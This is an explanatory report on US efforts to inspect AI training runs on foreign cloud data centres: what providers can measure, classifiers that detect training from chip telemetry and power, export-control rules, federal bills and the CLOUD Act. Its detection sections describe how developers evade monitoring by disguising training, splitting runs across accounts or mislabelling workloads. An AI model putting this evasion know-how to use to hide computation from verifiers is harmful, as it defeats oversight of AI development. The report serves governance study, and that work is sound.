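# US inspection of AI training runs and the limits set by sovereign clouds, EU law and Chinese law

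## What a cloud provider can see of a training run

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. For the largest models, it takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for months. Few organisations own that many chips, so developers often rent them from cloud companies, the largest of which are the American firms Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued in *Governing Through the Cloud* that these companies could serve as a checkpoint for AI regulation, much as banks check their customers for money laundering. The US government has tried to make them report what some customers train. These companies also run data centres in many other countries, where contracts and local law restrict who may inspect a customer's work.

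Four parties have a stake in such a check. The developer trains the model, and the provider rents out the computing power. The home state is the country whose law governs the provider as a whole, here usually the United States, and the host state is the country where the data centre and the data are located. If a developer rents chips from Microsoft in Sweden, the home state is the United States and the host state is Sweden. Microsoft could not meet all its obligations if the United States imposed an inspection mandate, meaning a legal duty to examine or report on training runs, while Swedish or EU law forbade the disclosure or Microsoft's contract promised the developer that nobody would look. The conflict is more or less serious depending on what information the inspection requires, because a provider already knows some things about a run, can measure others from outside, and has deliberately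 blocked its own access to the rest.

### How a large run occupies a rented cluster

A developer first orders a number of machines with a given type of chip for a given number of weeks. The provider reserves the machines and connects them with very fast links. The largest models do not fit on one chip, so the developer must split the work across several. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) describes the usual methods, which large runs combine. Each chip can hold a copy of the model and read a different slice of the training data, different chips can hold different layers of the model, or several chips can share the arithmetic inside one layer.

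However the developer divides the work, it repeats one cycle. The model makes a prediction (the forward pass), the software calculates how each of the model's parameters contributed to the error (the backward pass), and then it adjusts the parameters. The chips must pool their corrections before the next cycle can start, so they all compute at the same time and then all wait for the network. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, put each cycle at about a second, with power draw high while the chips compute and lower while they communicate. From outside, a large run looks like thousands of chips working at a steady rate for weeks, with heavy traffic among them and, as Heim and colleagues expected, little traffic to the internet.

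### The three layers of visibility

The provider's account records, which it keeps in the ordinary course of business, contain the customer's name, billing address, bank details, tax number and contract, and the internet addresses from which the customer's staff log in. These records show who the customer claims to be, but Heim and colleagues warn that customers can falsify much of this information. They propose that providers treat the few customers who rent on a very large scale as banks treat high-risk clients, and find out who ultimately owns them.

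A cloud provider can measure usage without opening the customer's work. It records chip types and hours for billing, and a customer can hardly falsify these. Providers also record power consumption and the traffic between machines for maintenance, and some record how busy each chip's cores and memory are. Google Cloud's *Workload monitoring with ML Diagnostics* describes a service that creates a record for every job running on Google's own AI chips through its job-scheduling system, lists the machines the job occupies and tracks how much of the time the chips are active. By contrast, *Workload Intelligence*, from Microsoft's research division, describes customers' work as "largely opaque" to the cloud, with the platform typically learning only what type of virtual machine the customer chose. The two accounts are compatible because Microsoft's researchers describe cloud computing in general,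 while Google's service exists to catch stalls and slowdowns in AI jobs, which gives Google a commercial reason to watch those jobs closely.

Workload content includes the code, the training data, the logs and the model weights (the numbers that make up the finished model). It sits on the provider's disks, but only the developer can normally read it. Google Cloud's privacy notice defines "Service Data" to cover accounts, payments, settings and usage details, and excludes "Customer Data" from it. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, builds the separation into its machines. Its documentation describes hosts that no person can log in to, with no mechanism for reading a customer's memory or encrypted storage, and maintenance staff who can use only a short list of logged commands. AWS's *Operator access* adds a commitment in the customer agreement to prevent unauthorised access by staff. The distinction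 matters for an inspection order because a company can break a contractual commitment quickly but needs engineering work to get past a technical barrier. Customers can further restrict the provider's access by using their own encryption keys and confidential computing, which is hardware protection that isolates data even while the chip processes it.

Heim and colleagues rejected direct access to customers' code and data as an oversight method. They noted that providers' terms allow such access only to keep the cluster healthy or when the law compels it. An inspection mandate would be legal compulsion, but it is disputed whether compulsion by the home state counts in the host state.

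When the cloud provider is also the developer, one company holds all three layers. Google, for example, trains its own models on its own machines. No customer contract can prevent an inspection in that case, though the law of the host state still may.

### What chips and hours add up to

Suppose a customer rents 20,000 H100s, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, for 150 days. Each H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Chips in a real run spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume 40% of that peak. The 150 days contain 12.96 million seconds, and the total is

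20,000 × 989 trillion × 0.40 × 12.96 million ≈ 1.03 × 10²⁶ operations.

That is just over 10²⁶, the threshold above which a since-revoked 2023 US executive order required developers to report a run. The provider can calculate this from its invoices, except for the 40% utilization, which it must guess unless it measures how busy the chips are. The same rental yields 0.77 × 10²⁶ operations at 30%, which is below the threshold, and 1.28 × 10²⁶ at 50%. Heim and colleagues gave about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% as an example of a run that reaches the threshold, but at the peak speed used here that cluster would deliver nearly 1.6 × 10²⁶. A provider that does not know the number format can also be wrong by a factor of two. For example, the peak speed of the A100, the H100's predecessor, is 312 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and 624 trillion in 8-bit.

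A developer can calculate a training run's total operations from the number of parameters in the model and the amount of text it is trained on. Training takes about six operations per parameter for every token (word fragment), so a model with a trillion parameters reaches 10²⁶ operations after roughly 17 trillion tokens. The provider knows neither number, because both are workload content.

The provider obtains an upper bound on the computation a customer used, which is most useful for ruling customers out. A customer running a thousand H100s at full speed for 150 days could not have exceeded 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations in 16-bit arithmetic, so it did not cross the threshold on that cluster. The customer with 20,000 chips could have crossed it, but it could also have trained a dozen smaller models or spent half the time on inference (running a finished model to answer users' requests). The total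 also does not show what data the model learned from or whether anyone tested it for dangerous abilities. Heim and colleagues concluded that a provider cannot confirm the type of training data, or whether the developer ran a particular safety evaluation, without access to the customer's code and data.

### Telling training from other work

A provider may not be able to tell reliably whether a customer's chips were training a model. Heim and colleagues surveyed the evidence in 2024 and found that the best classifiers, programs that sort jobs by their measured behaviour, had distinguished AI models of ten different designs with 95% accuracy. They doubted that this would carry over to commercial clusters, because researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on few types of hardware and with more uniform software than real customers use. They also thought that even a 5% error rate might be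 too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory in use, sampled once a second and without access to code or data. Across 1,404 runs on nine chip models, its classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and mistook about 3% of other work for training. It did worse when developers disguised their training, catching between 43% and 87% of runs with the hardest disguises, which were new to it. But it caught at least 99.6% of disguised runs that used several chips together. These resemble a large training run much more closely than single-chip runs do, although the biggest machine in the study had only eight chips.

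These figures hold only if the readings are honest. A cloud customer does not normally control the system software beneath its rented machine, so the provider can trust what it collects. The readings could not be assumed honest if a customer rented bare machines and installed everything itself, or if a provider trained its own models and reported on itself. Other researchers have therefore turned to sensors that an inspector could own. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of one H200 chip and separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that the classifier had not seen. Training is recognisable because the chip adjusts the model's parameters at the end of each cycle. During that step, it mostly moves data in and out of memory and draws current in a distinctive,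 quieter pattern. Their method needs physical access and probably a continuing presence on site, so using it at a data centre abroad would require a US inspector, or somebody acting for one, on the host state's territory.

A meter on the building's power supply would be less intrusive. Kimpson and colleagues looked for the once-a-second rhythm in simulated data, since operators do not share power measurements for whole facilities. They detected at least 96% of openly conducted training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. They note that errors can occur even when the operator is not trying to evade detection. Bulk inference can repeat the same kind of cycle and trigger a false alarm, and equipment that smooths the load for the grid can flatten the signal.

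The newest approach compares a chip's activity with what its operator declared, rather than trying to recognise training in general. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a chip's current during the declared work, here inference and idling, and then flagged anything that looked different. The check flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. Run continuously, it found all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The test used one chip and one small model. The check also depends on a good reference recording. Without a recording of the idle chip, it raised false alarms almost constantly whenever the chip was idle, and when the reference was contaminated with training, it could miss training without any warning. Still, an inspector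 may learn more from a customer's declaration and an outside measurement together than from either alone.

Power use is a better guide to the kind of work than to its amount, for which the provider's invoices are firmer evidence. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much undeclared computation a power record could not rule out if the operator set out to deceive. In the worst case, on A100 chips, this was 1.16 times the most the machine could have done in its declared number format. Extra checks, such as re-running the declared work, reduced the figure to 0.059 times at best.

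Training is also changing in ways that may make it harder to tell apart from inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, a scoring method rates them, and the developer adjusts the model accordingly. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that this kind of training spends most of its time generating answers rather than adjusting parameters, and *Jet-RL* (2026) likewise finds that the generating stage comes to dominate. Developers usually run that stage on the same software that serves customers, so such a run may look like inference for most of its duration. The 2026 classifiers have hardly been tested on such runs. Rahman and Tajdari divide their 867 training runs into supervised, distributed, fine-tuning and disguised runs, with no category for reinforcement learning. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference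 may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think number format is unlikely to separate training from inference reliably, since some developers already train in low precision.

How much these errors matter depends on how many customers a provider screens. At a 3% error rate, a provider that checked 1,000 innocent jobs would wrongly flag about 30. If it first excluded customers whose chips and hours could not add up to a large run, it would have few left to misjudge. Seferis and Fist build their method around such a filter. It compares a job's total operations, its operations per second and the bandwidth between its machines with fixed limits. A job above all three counts as training, a job above one or two counts as "potentially training", and the provider examines the doubtful cases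 further. They accept extra false alarms in order to miss few training runs, and they consider the harm small because so few companies can afford runs of this size. That is reasonable inside one country, but across a border the host state or the contract may forbid the further examination, and a false alarm does considerably more harm.

The filter also fails if each provider looks only at its own customers. A developer can split a run among several accounts or several companies so that every piece stays under the legal threshold. Scher and Thiergart advise inspectors to assume that a cloud's many customers could be one coordinated actor. Seferis and Fist would therefore set the first limit at 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the 2023 reporting threshold, and have providers share their records with one another or with a central body. They argue that most of the necessary data already exists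 and that the main challenge is getting jurisdictions such as the United States, the EU and China to agree on a common procedure.

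## What US rules and bills would have inspected

No US rule in force in early December 2026 appears to require a cloud provider to open a customer's workload. Federal rules on rented computing power cover only account records and usage measurements, and they bind whoever sells or holds the chips. Bills in Congress would reach further into the workload, but they would bind the developer. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 law on data that US companies hold abroad, serves particular investigations and does not assign anyone to monitor training runs. A January 2024 rule that never took effect came closest to making providers themselves report on training.

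### The plan to make cloud providers report

The 2024 proposal grew out of two executive orders. In January 2021 President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. It was aimed at hackers who rented US servers under false names. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 called for providers to also tell the government when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

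Commerce put both duties into one proposed rule. A provider would have had to collect each customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to log in, and verify the customer's identity. It would also have had to certify its procedures to Commerce every year. Providers with an approved programme against abuse of their services could have asked for an exemption from the identity checks.

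Once a provider knew of a foreign customer's training run that could produce a model with dangerous cyber capabilities, it would have had 15 days to report the run. The report would have included the customer's identity, an estimate of the number of operations in the run, its expected start and end dates, the type of chip, and the customer's security practices, including how it protected the model weights. The provider could have taken the customer's identity and the chip type from its own records and estimated the operations from the number of chips and how long they ran, but it would have had to ask the customer about security. None of these items would have required the provider to read code or data.

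That made the proposal fairly easy to reconcile with a promise not to look inside, but it meant the provider had to judge a model's cyber abilities without seeing the model. The 2023 order dealt with this by using 10²⁶ operations as a stand-in for dangerous capability until Commerce set a better test.

The duty applied to American companies, including their foreign branches, and made them responsible for foreign firms that resold their services. An American provider would have had to file the same report on a foreign customer's training run in Sweden as on one in Virginia. None of the later rules covers providers abroad in this way.

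Commerce had not issued a final rule when Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction to require training reports but left in place the 2021 order on customer identification, which Trump had signed in his first term. A future administration would therefore need a new basis only for the training reports.

The same revocation undercut a second proposal. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, had proposed that American developers report quarterly on training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Companies would also have reported any cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second that they owned or planned to acquire. That threshold equals about 100,000 H100s, so the rule would have applied to only a few companies.

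The AI Diffusion Rule, issued a week before Biden left office, set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and put the weights of some models under export control. The weight controls created a problem for cloud companies, because a foreign customer who trained a model on US machines might then take the weights home. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explained that a provider could in some cases have aided a violation, and that it was expected only to ask whether the customer meant to export the model and to apply for a licence if one was required. Exporters had until mid-May 2025, 120 days after publication, to comply, but that month BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

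### The licence duty of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy the best American chips could rent them in a third country. BIS had advised in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a grid or cloud fell outside the export rules, and repeated this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A new rule, in force since 19 November, narrows that exemption considerably. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the chip restrictions, and credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing it.

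The central provision, 15 C.F.R. 744.24, requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips when the party doing so knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to supply a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says BIS will decide licence applications case by case.

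The rule covers cloud computing through the hardware, without declaring cloud computing to be an export. Under US export law, a "transfer (in-country)" includes a change in what an item is used for, even if the item stays where it is. A data centre in Malaysia that buys chips to serve Malaysian banks and later rents them to a Chinese developer has therefore transferred them. In that case, BIS requires the data centre's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, to obtain a licence, even if that company took no part in the original purchase.

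US jurisdiction also extends to foreign-made equipment that contains the chips. Export law normally ignores small amounts of American content in a foreign product. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), this rule has no such allowance, so a covered US chip stays covered when a foreign manufacturer builds it into a server. A foreign company with no American owner or customers can therefore need US government permission to sign a rental contract. The requirement depends on where the technology came from, unlike an order to an American provider, which would depend on the provider's nationality.

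#### What 12,000,000 TPP amounts to

The licence duty applies when the computing power supplied exceeds 12,000,000 TPP. TPP, short for total processing performance, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. For an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, that gives

989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP per chip, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips.

The threshold is thus about 760 H100s, or 95 of the usual eight-chip servers. It is about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which are a little more than twice as fast.

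Multiplying by bit length lets regulators compare chips that work in different number formats. Dividing 12,000,000 by 16 gives 750,000 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take

10²⁶ ÷ (750,000 × 10¹² × 0.40) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds,

which is about ten and a half years. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would roughly halve the time, and it would still take more than five years.

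| Cluster | H100s | TPP | Time to 10²⁶ operations at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence threshold, November 2026 | about 760 | 12 million | 10.6 years |
| The 20,000-chip rental worked out earlier | 20,000 | 316 million | 146 days |
| Cluster-reporting threshold proposed in September 2024 | about 101,000 | 1.6 billion | 29 days |

A customer can cross the threshold with 760 H100s, far too few to train a frontier model from scratch. This fits BIS's stated purpose of restricting the running of advanced models as well as their training, since 760 H100s can serve a finished model to many users or adapt an existing one. But it makes the threshold a poor guide to who is training a large model. The threshold also ignores how long the chips are rented, so a customer renting 800 H100s for a month would exceed it, but one renting 700 for three years would not. It would take 760 H100s about 39 days to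 reach 10²⁴ operations, Seferis and Fist's limit for a first screening.

Spreading chips over several buildings may not keep an operator below the threshold. It applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Big cloud companies build their regions in much the same way, so an operator that serves a Chinese customer with 400 H100s in Singapore and another 400 in Johor may have to count them together. The firm suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese-owned customers from the rest.

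How to count chips across customers is less clear. BIS describes access for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster's summary refers to "companies", so an operator with two unrelated Chinese customers using 500 chips each may not know whether it exceeds the threshold. The linked-sites test also may not cover a customer that rents 700 chips from each of several unconnected providers. Such a customer would struggle to train one large model without fast links between the providers, but it could easily serve users that way. Morrison Foerster expects industry to comment on the threshold and the counting method. BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027.

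#### What an operator has to know about its customers

The licence duty depends on "knowledge" at the time of the transaction, which US export rules define broadly to include awareness of a high probability that something is true. Officials can infer that awareness if a company deliberately ignores facts or avoids learning them, so an operator that never asks who owns its customers may still be found to have knowledge. BIS states that data centres and chip exporters must perform "robust due diligence", including on direct and indirect ownership or control from the listed countries.

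Exporters had some practice at this. In guidance summarised in Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, BIS told them earlier in 2026 to establish, before shipping, where a customer and its ultimate parent have their headquarters. The new rule extends this work to the data centre operator and makes it continuous. Suppose a Thai operator rents 1,000 H100s to a Singaporean start-up. The operator has to find out who ultimately owns the start-up and whether it is renting on behalf of someone else, since indirect access counts too. The operator also has to convert its invoices into TPP. It would presumably have to check again if a Chinese company bought the start-up a year later.

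All this information comes from account records and usage measurements. Ownership is the easiest part for a customer to fake, so the rule is weakest against a buyer who sets up a shell company with a plausible owner. Inspecting the workload itself would not necessarily expose that buyer either.

One exception does depend on what the chips are doing. Operators need no licence for "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show their users, because BIS does not consider them a comparable threat. This gives customers an incentive to mislabel their workloads. Large social media companies train recommenders on the same kind of chip as language models, so an operator with such a customer from China must decide whether to believe its description. The classifiers described earlier have not shown that they can tell the two kinds of training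 apart. The operator could ask for a written declaration and compare it with traffic and power readings, or ask to inspect the workload itself. Operators have a stronger reason to want that inspection under this exception than under any other rule now in force, but the exception does not require it.

The rule also does not require a foreign operator to hand over a customer's files. An operator that does not want to describe its customer to the US government can turn the customer away or keep it below the threshold, so that no licence is needed. This makes the rule much easier to reconcile with foreign secrecy laws than an inspection mandate would be. The customer loses computing power, but nobody outside the company sees its data.

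#### Services that were already running

Under section 744.24(b)(3), operators that supplied such customers before 19 November must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, if they wish to continue, or "face future export restrictions". Those restrictions threaten their supply of chips. A data centre that cannot buy the next generation of chips will lose its customers within a few years, so the sanction works even on a company that no American court could reach.

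The provision is hard to reconcile with BIS's earlier advice to the industry. Operators had relied on its 2009 and 2014 opinions, and Greenberg Traurig reports that its guidance from earlier in 2026 let genuine operators already using advanced chips continue if they otherwise followed the rules. Morrison Foerster calls the new rule's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments "significant but contestable".

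BIS also put pressure on the countries that host the data centres. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt from that requirement if the exporter meets certain reporting conditions, but the worldwide control on serving Chinese-owned customers still applies to them. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, tighter chip licensing or a lower standing in the US export-control system. A host state such as Malaysia could face these measures if it passed a law that stopped operators from checking their customers' ownership.

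### Customer lists and inspections as a condition of supply

A rule that BIS published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January has more extensive requirements about customers but covers fewer sales. It applies to chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H200, that are exported from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS previously presumed that it would refuse these exports, but it now considers them case by case if the exporter supplies certifications, several of which concern people who would use the chips remotely.

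The exporter must describe how the Chinese buyer checks its customers. If the buyer intends to rent out the chips, the exporter must also get from it, and give to BIS, a list of the intended remote users that are located in, or ultimately owned from, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. The exporter gets no favourable review without this list, even if Chinese law bars the buyer from handing it over.

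Two further certifications concern the models. The exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor any customer renting from it will transfer weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application, unless BIS agrees. It must also verify that military users and other barred parties will not get remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips. Both commitments concern the content of workloads, so a Chinese provider could write them into its customer contracts but would have trouble knowing whether customers kept them.

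BIS reserves the right to confirm the certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate", but the rule does not specify which methods it could use inside a Chinese data centre. The rule requires one independent inspection, by a US-headquartered laboratory with no financial stake in the sale. The laboratory tests a sample of the chips on American soil before shipment to confirm that they are no faster than the exporter claims. This inspection takes place while the chips are still within reach of US law and does not cover how they are used afterwards.

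An older programme did provide for on-site inspection. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) let data centres in specified countries apply for a standing approval, after which suppliers could ship them chips without a separate licence each time. The Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State reviewed each applicant. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded* lists what approval might involve: assurances from the host government, an agreement to facilitate on-site compliance reviews, extensive physical and digital security, and regular reports. The operator agreed to inspection in return for chips, and the host state could consent beforehand. The November rule only requires a licence, but BIS could in principle attach similar terms to the licences it grants.

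### Bills that would inspect the developer

The export rules govern who gets computing power, while legislators have mostly addressed the danger of models by regulating developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), finds an emerging consensus on this approach among states and foreign governments. Under it, regulators learn how a company plans to manage risk, but very little about any particular training run.

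The most developed federal bill builds on the same idea. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with four co-sponsors. The bill came seven weeks after a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes that pace as fast for Congress on any subject. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes that draft as the most serious bipartisan attempt so far at comprehensive AI legislation.

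As printed, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, sorts developers by size. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A "large" developer has trained or begun training such a model and, over the past three years, had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" developer had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

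Under the bill, large developers would publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and hire an auditor every year to check that they follow it. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Very large developers would also be assessed by an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The verifier would go beyond compliance and judge whether the framework, governance and monitoring are adequate.

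The depth of an inspection would depend on the verifier's plan, which does not yet exist. Each applicant for a licence must submit a plan with its benchmarks, technologies and methods, and the Under Secretary must find every element adequate. A verifier could propose to read policies and interview staff, or to test the model and examine training logs. The bill does give verifiers a reason to be thorough, because a verifier can lose its licence if it passes a company whose models turn out to be inadequately protected. The exception is a verifier that had reported the weakness and recommended a remedy that would have worked.

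The definitions do not cover cloud providers or data centres. They reach abroad only by defining a frontier developer as an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce". The place of training does not matter, so an American company that trained its model in Norway would have the same duties as one that trained it in Texas. The size tests count affiliates, which makes it harder to avoid them by training through a small foreign subsidiary. A foreign developer that sells its model to Americans would seem to fall within the definition too. One with no American business would probably be outside the bill, even if it rented all its chips from Microsoft.

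On 4 December 2026 the news site Transformer compared three competing proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*: a revised FRONTIER Act from Trahan, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, organise evaluations of models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. They differ in how much discretion they leave companies. The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

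Two other bills would require developers to give the government the model itself. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would have them give the weights to the National Security Agency 21 days before release. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Energy Department test systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to supply the code, training data, weights and details of the training on request. A company that deployed a system without complying would pay at least $1 million a day.

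These bills would bring inspectors in at different times. Warner's 21 days and Schiff's approval both come after the run is over, when the company may already have been using the model internally for months. An evaluator stationed in the company could follow a run in progress and notice, for example, that the developer had skipped a planned safety test. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill lists the widest range of materials, but officials need to know what to ask for. The finished weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at 16 bits each, take up about two terabytes and fit on a single disk. The training data and logs can be far larger and are more likely to contain other people's personal information.

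All of these bills put their main duty on the developer, which makes inspection abroad more practical because a developer can read its own workload wherever the machines are. An evaluator in a San Francisco office could watch a run in Sweden through the developer's login, and the provider would not have to break a promise or defeat its own security. The law of the host state remains a constraint, because sending weights from a European data centre to the National Security Agency is a transfer of data to a foreign authority, no matter who sends them.

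The White House can act without Congress through Executive Order 14409 and a task force with a deadline of 31 December 2026 for external auditors. An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it can bind a private company only if a statute authorizes it. Biden's 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act to make developers report, and on emergency economic powers for the duties of cloud providers. Voluntary audits would not need statutory authority, but companies could refuse them.

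The rules and bills almost entirely leave out foreign developers that rent chips from American providers, have no owners in embargoed countries and do no business in the United States. The November rule covers customers owned from China and the other embargoed countries, and the bills cover developers that do business in the United States. Neither covers a Saudi or French developer that rents 20,000 chips from an American provider in Europe and sells nothing to Americans. The abandoned proposal of January 2024 would have covered it, because that rule applied to any foreign customer of an American provider. To learn about such a run today, US officials would have to serve the provider with an order for that particular customer's data.

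## How US orders reach data held abroad

An American court can order a company to produce records held in another country if the court has jurisdiction over the company and the company controls the records. Keeping data in Sweden therefore does little to protect a French developer that rents chips there from Microsoft. The developer's protection depends more on whether a US statute authorises the order and on what the court does if Swedish or EU law forbids Microsoft to comply.

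### The control test

A company that receives such an order must produce whatever is in its "possession, custody, or control". Control is the widest of these terms because it covers records that someone else holds but the company can obtain. In 1959 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled on the tax authorities' demand for records from an overseas branch of First National City Bank. It held that the bank had enough control to produce them if any officer could have them sent to head office for a business purpose.

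Legal scholars at the University of Cologne applied this reasoning to cloud companies in an opinion for Germany's interior ministry. The opinion became public only after a freedom of information request, according to heise online's *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data*. The scholars concluded that an American parent generally controls the data its foreign subsidiary holds, because it can instruct the subsidiary to send it. The court needs no power over the subsidiary, since it orders the parent to produce the data and can punish it for refusing. Microsoft could not refuse merely because a Swedish subsidiary ran the machines.

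American courts disagree on what control requires. Some look for the practical ability to get the records, others for a legal right to them. A parent company normally has both when it owns a subsidiary outright. The difference matters if an American firm supplies the software and maintenance engineers for a German-owned data centre. The engineers might be able to copy a customer's files, which could amount to control under the practical test even if the contract gives their employer no right to take them.

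US courts have more difficulty reaching a foreign parent through its American subsidiary than the reverse. The Cologne scholars thought it less clear that US law covers the parent, and the court would also need jurisdiction over it. A foreign company that does even a little business in the US can be sued there over that business. In 2018 a federal appeals court in Boston let an American company sue Scrutinizer, a German software firm with no US office, because its website had brought in 156 American customers and almost $200,000. But in 2014 the Supreme Court refused to let an Argentine plaintiff sue Daimler in California over events in Argentina, although a Daimler subsidiary sold cars in California. A European provider with some American customers could therefore probably resist an order about a French developer's training run in Sweden for lack of jurisdiction, which Microsoft could not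 do because it is an American company.

What Microsoft would have to produce depends on what it can read. It can easily retrieve account records and usage measurements. But if only the customer holds the encryption key, the provider can send the customer's files only in unreadable form. The Cologne scholars thought such a provider would probably have no duty to disclose the contents, but warned that a court might punish it for giving up its access, since US procedure requires companies to keep evidence they know may be relevant. That risk seems greater for a provider that gives up access after learning of an investigation than for one like AWS, which says its hosts never had a mechanism for reading customers' memory.

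### Microsoft Ireland and the CLOUD Act

In 2013 US investigators obtained a warrant under the Stored Communications Act for an email account whose messages Microsoft stored in Dublin. That 1986 law governs when officials may demand data from communications and computing companies. Microsoft handed over the account information it kept in the United States but refused to fetch the messages from Ireland. It lost in the trial court but won its appeal to the Second Circuit in 2016.

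Microsoft's American staff could retrieve the messages, so the control test alone would have favoured the government. The appeals court instead relied on the presumption that a statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise, and it found no such indication in the 1986 Act. It rejected the government's argument that it was applying the Act at home, where Microsoft would hand over the messages. The court held that the Act mainly protects customers' privacy, and that the intrusion would occur in Ireland, where Microsoft would be collecting the messages on the government's behalf. Lawyers for a developer in Sweden could make much the same argument about a provider that opened a workload there for US inspectors.

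The government appealed to the Supreme Court, but Congress settled the matter first by passing the CLOUD Act in March 2018. The act's central provision, 18 U.S.C. 2713, requires a provider to preserve or disclose data in its possession, custody or control, whether the data is "within or outside" the country. The Supreme Court then dismissed the case because nothing remained to decide. *Defining the Scope of Possession Custody or Control* (Swire et al., 2020) explains that control has replaced location as the deciding factor for these orders.

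### Why an inspection would need its own statute

The Stored Communications Act already allowed US officials to demand data for criminal investigations. The CLOUD Act extended the geographical reach of those demands but added no new grounds for making them. The Swiss federal administration's *Bericht zum US Cloud Act*, a report on the law's consequences for Switzerland, describes the law's purpose as giving American law enforcement access to data about serious crimes.

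Under 18 U.S.C. 2703, investigators need a warrant for the contents of recent communications. A judge grants one only on probable cause, meaning good grounds to believe that the data will provide evidence of a crime. Investigators can demand some older or remotely processed material with a subpoena or a lesser court order if they notify the customer. They can get a customer's name and billing details more easily still. In national security cases, the FBI can demand such records, but not content, by letter without asking a judge first. It sent 11,158 of these letters in 2023.

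A prosecutor could reasonably argue that model weights fall within the Act. The Act applies to companies that offer storage or processing to the public, as cloud providers do, and it covers material "created by means of computer processing" of what a customer sent in. A developer uploads training data, and the rented chips compute the weights from it. But the Cologne scholars read the Act as covering communications, stored documents and customer records but no other business data. No court appears to have decided the question.

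Even if the weights are covered, the Act would be a poor basis for inspection. Neither training a large model nor skipping a safety test is a crime in the United States, so officials would usually have no probable cause. They would also have to know about a run before they could ask for its data. The Act requires a provider only to preserve and disclose the data it has, not to measure how busy the chips are, run a classifier or test a model.

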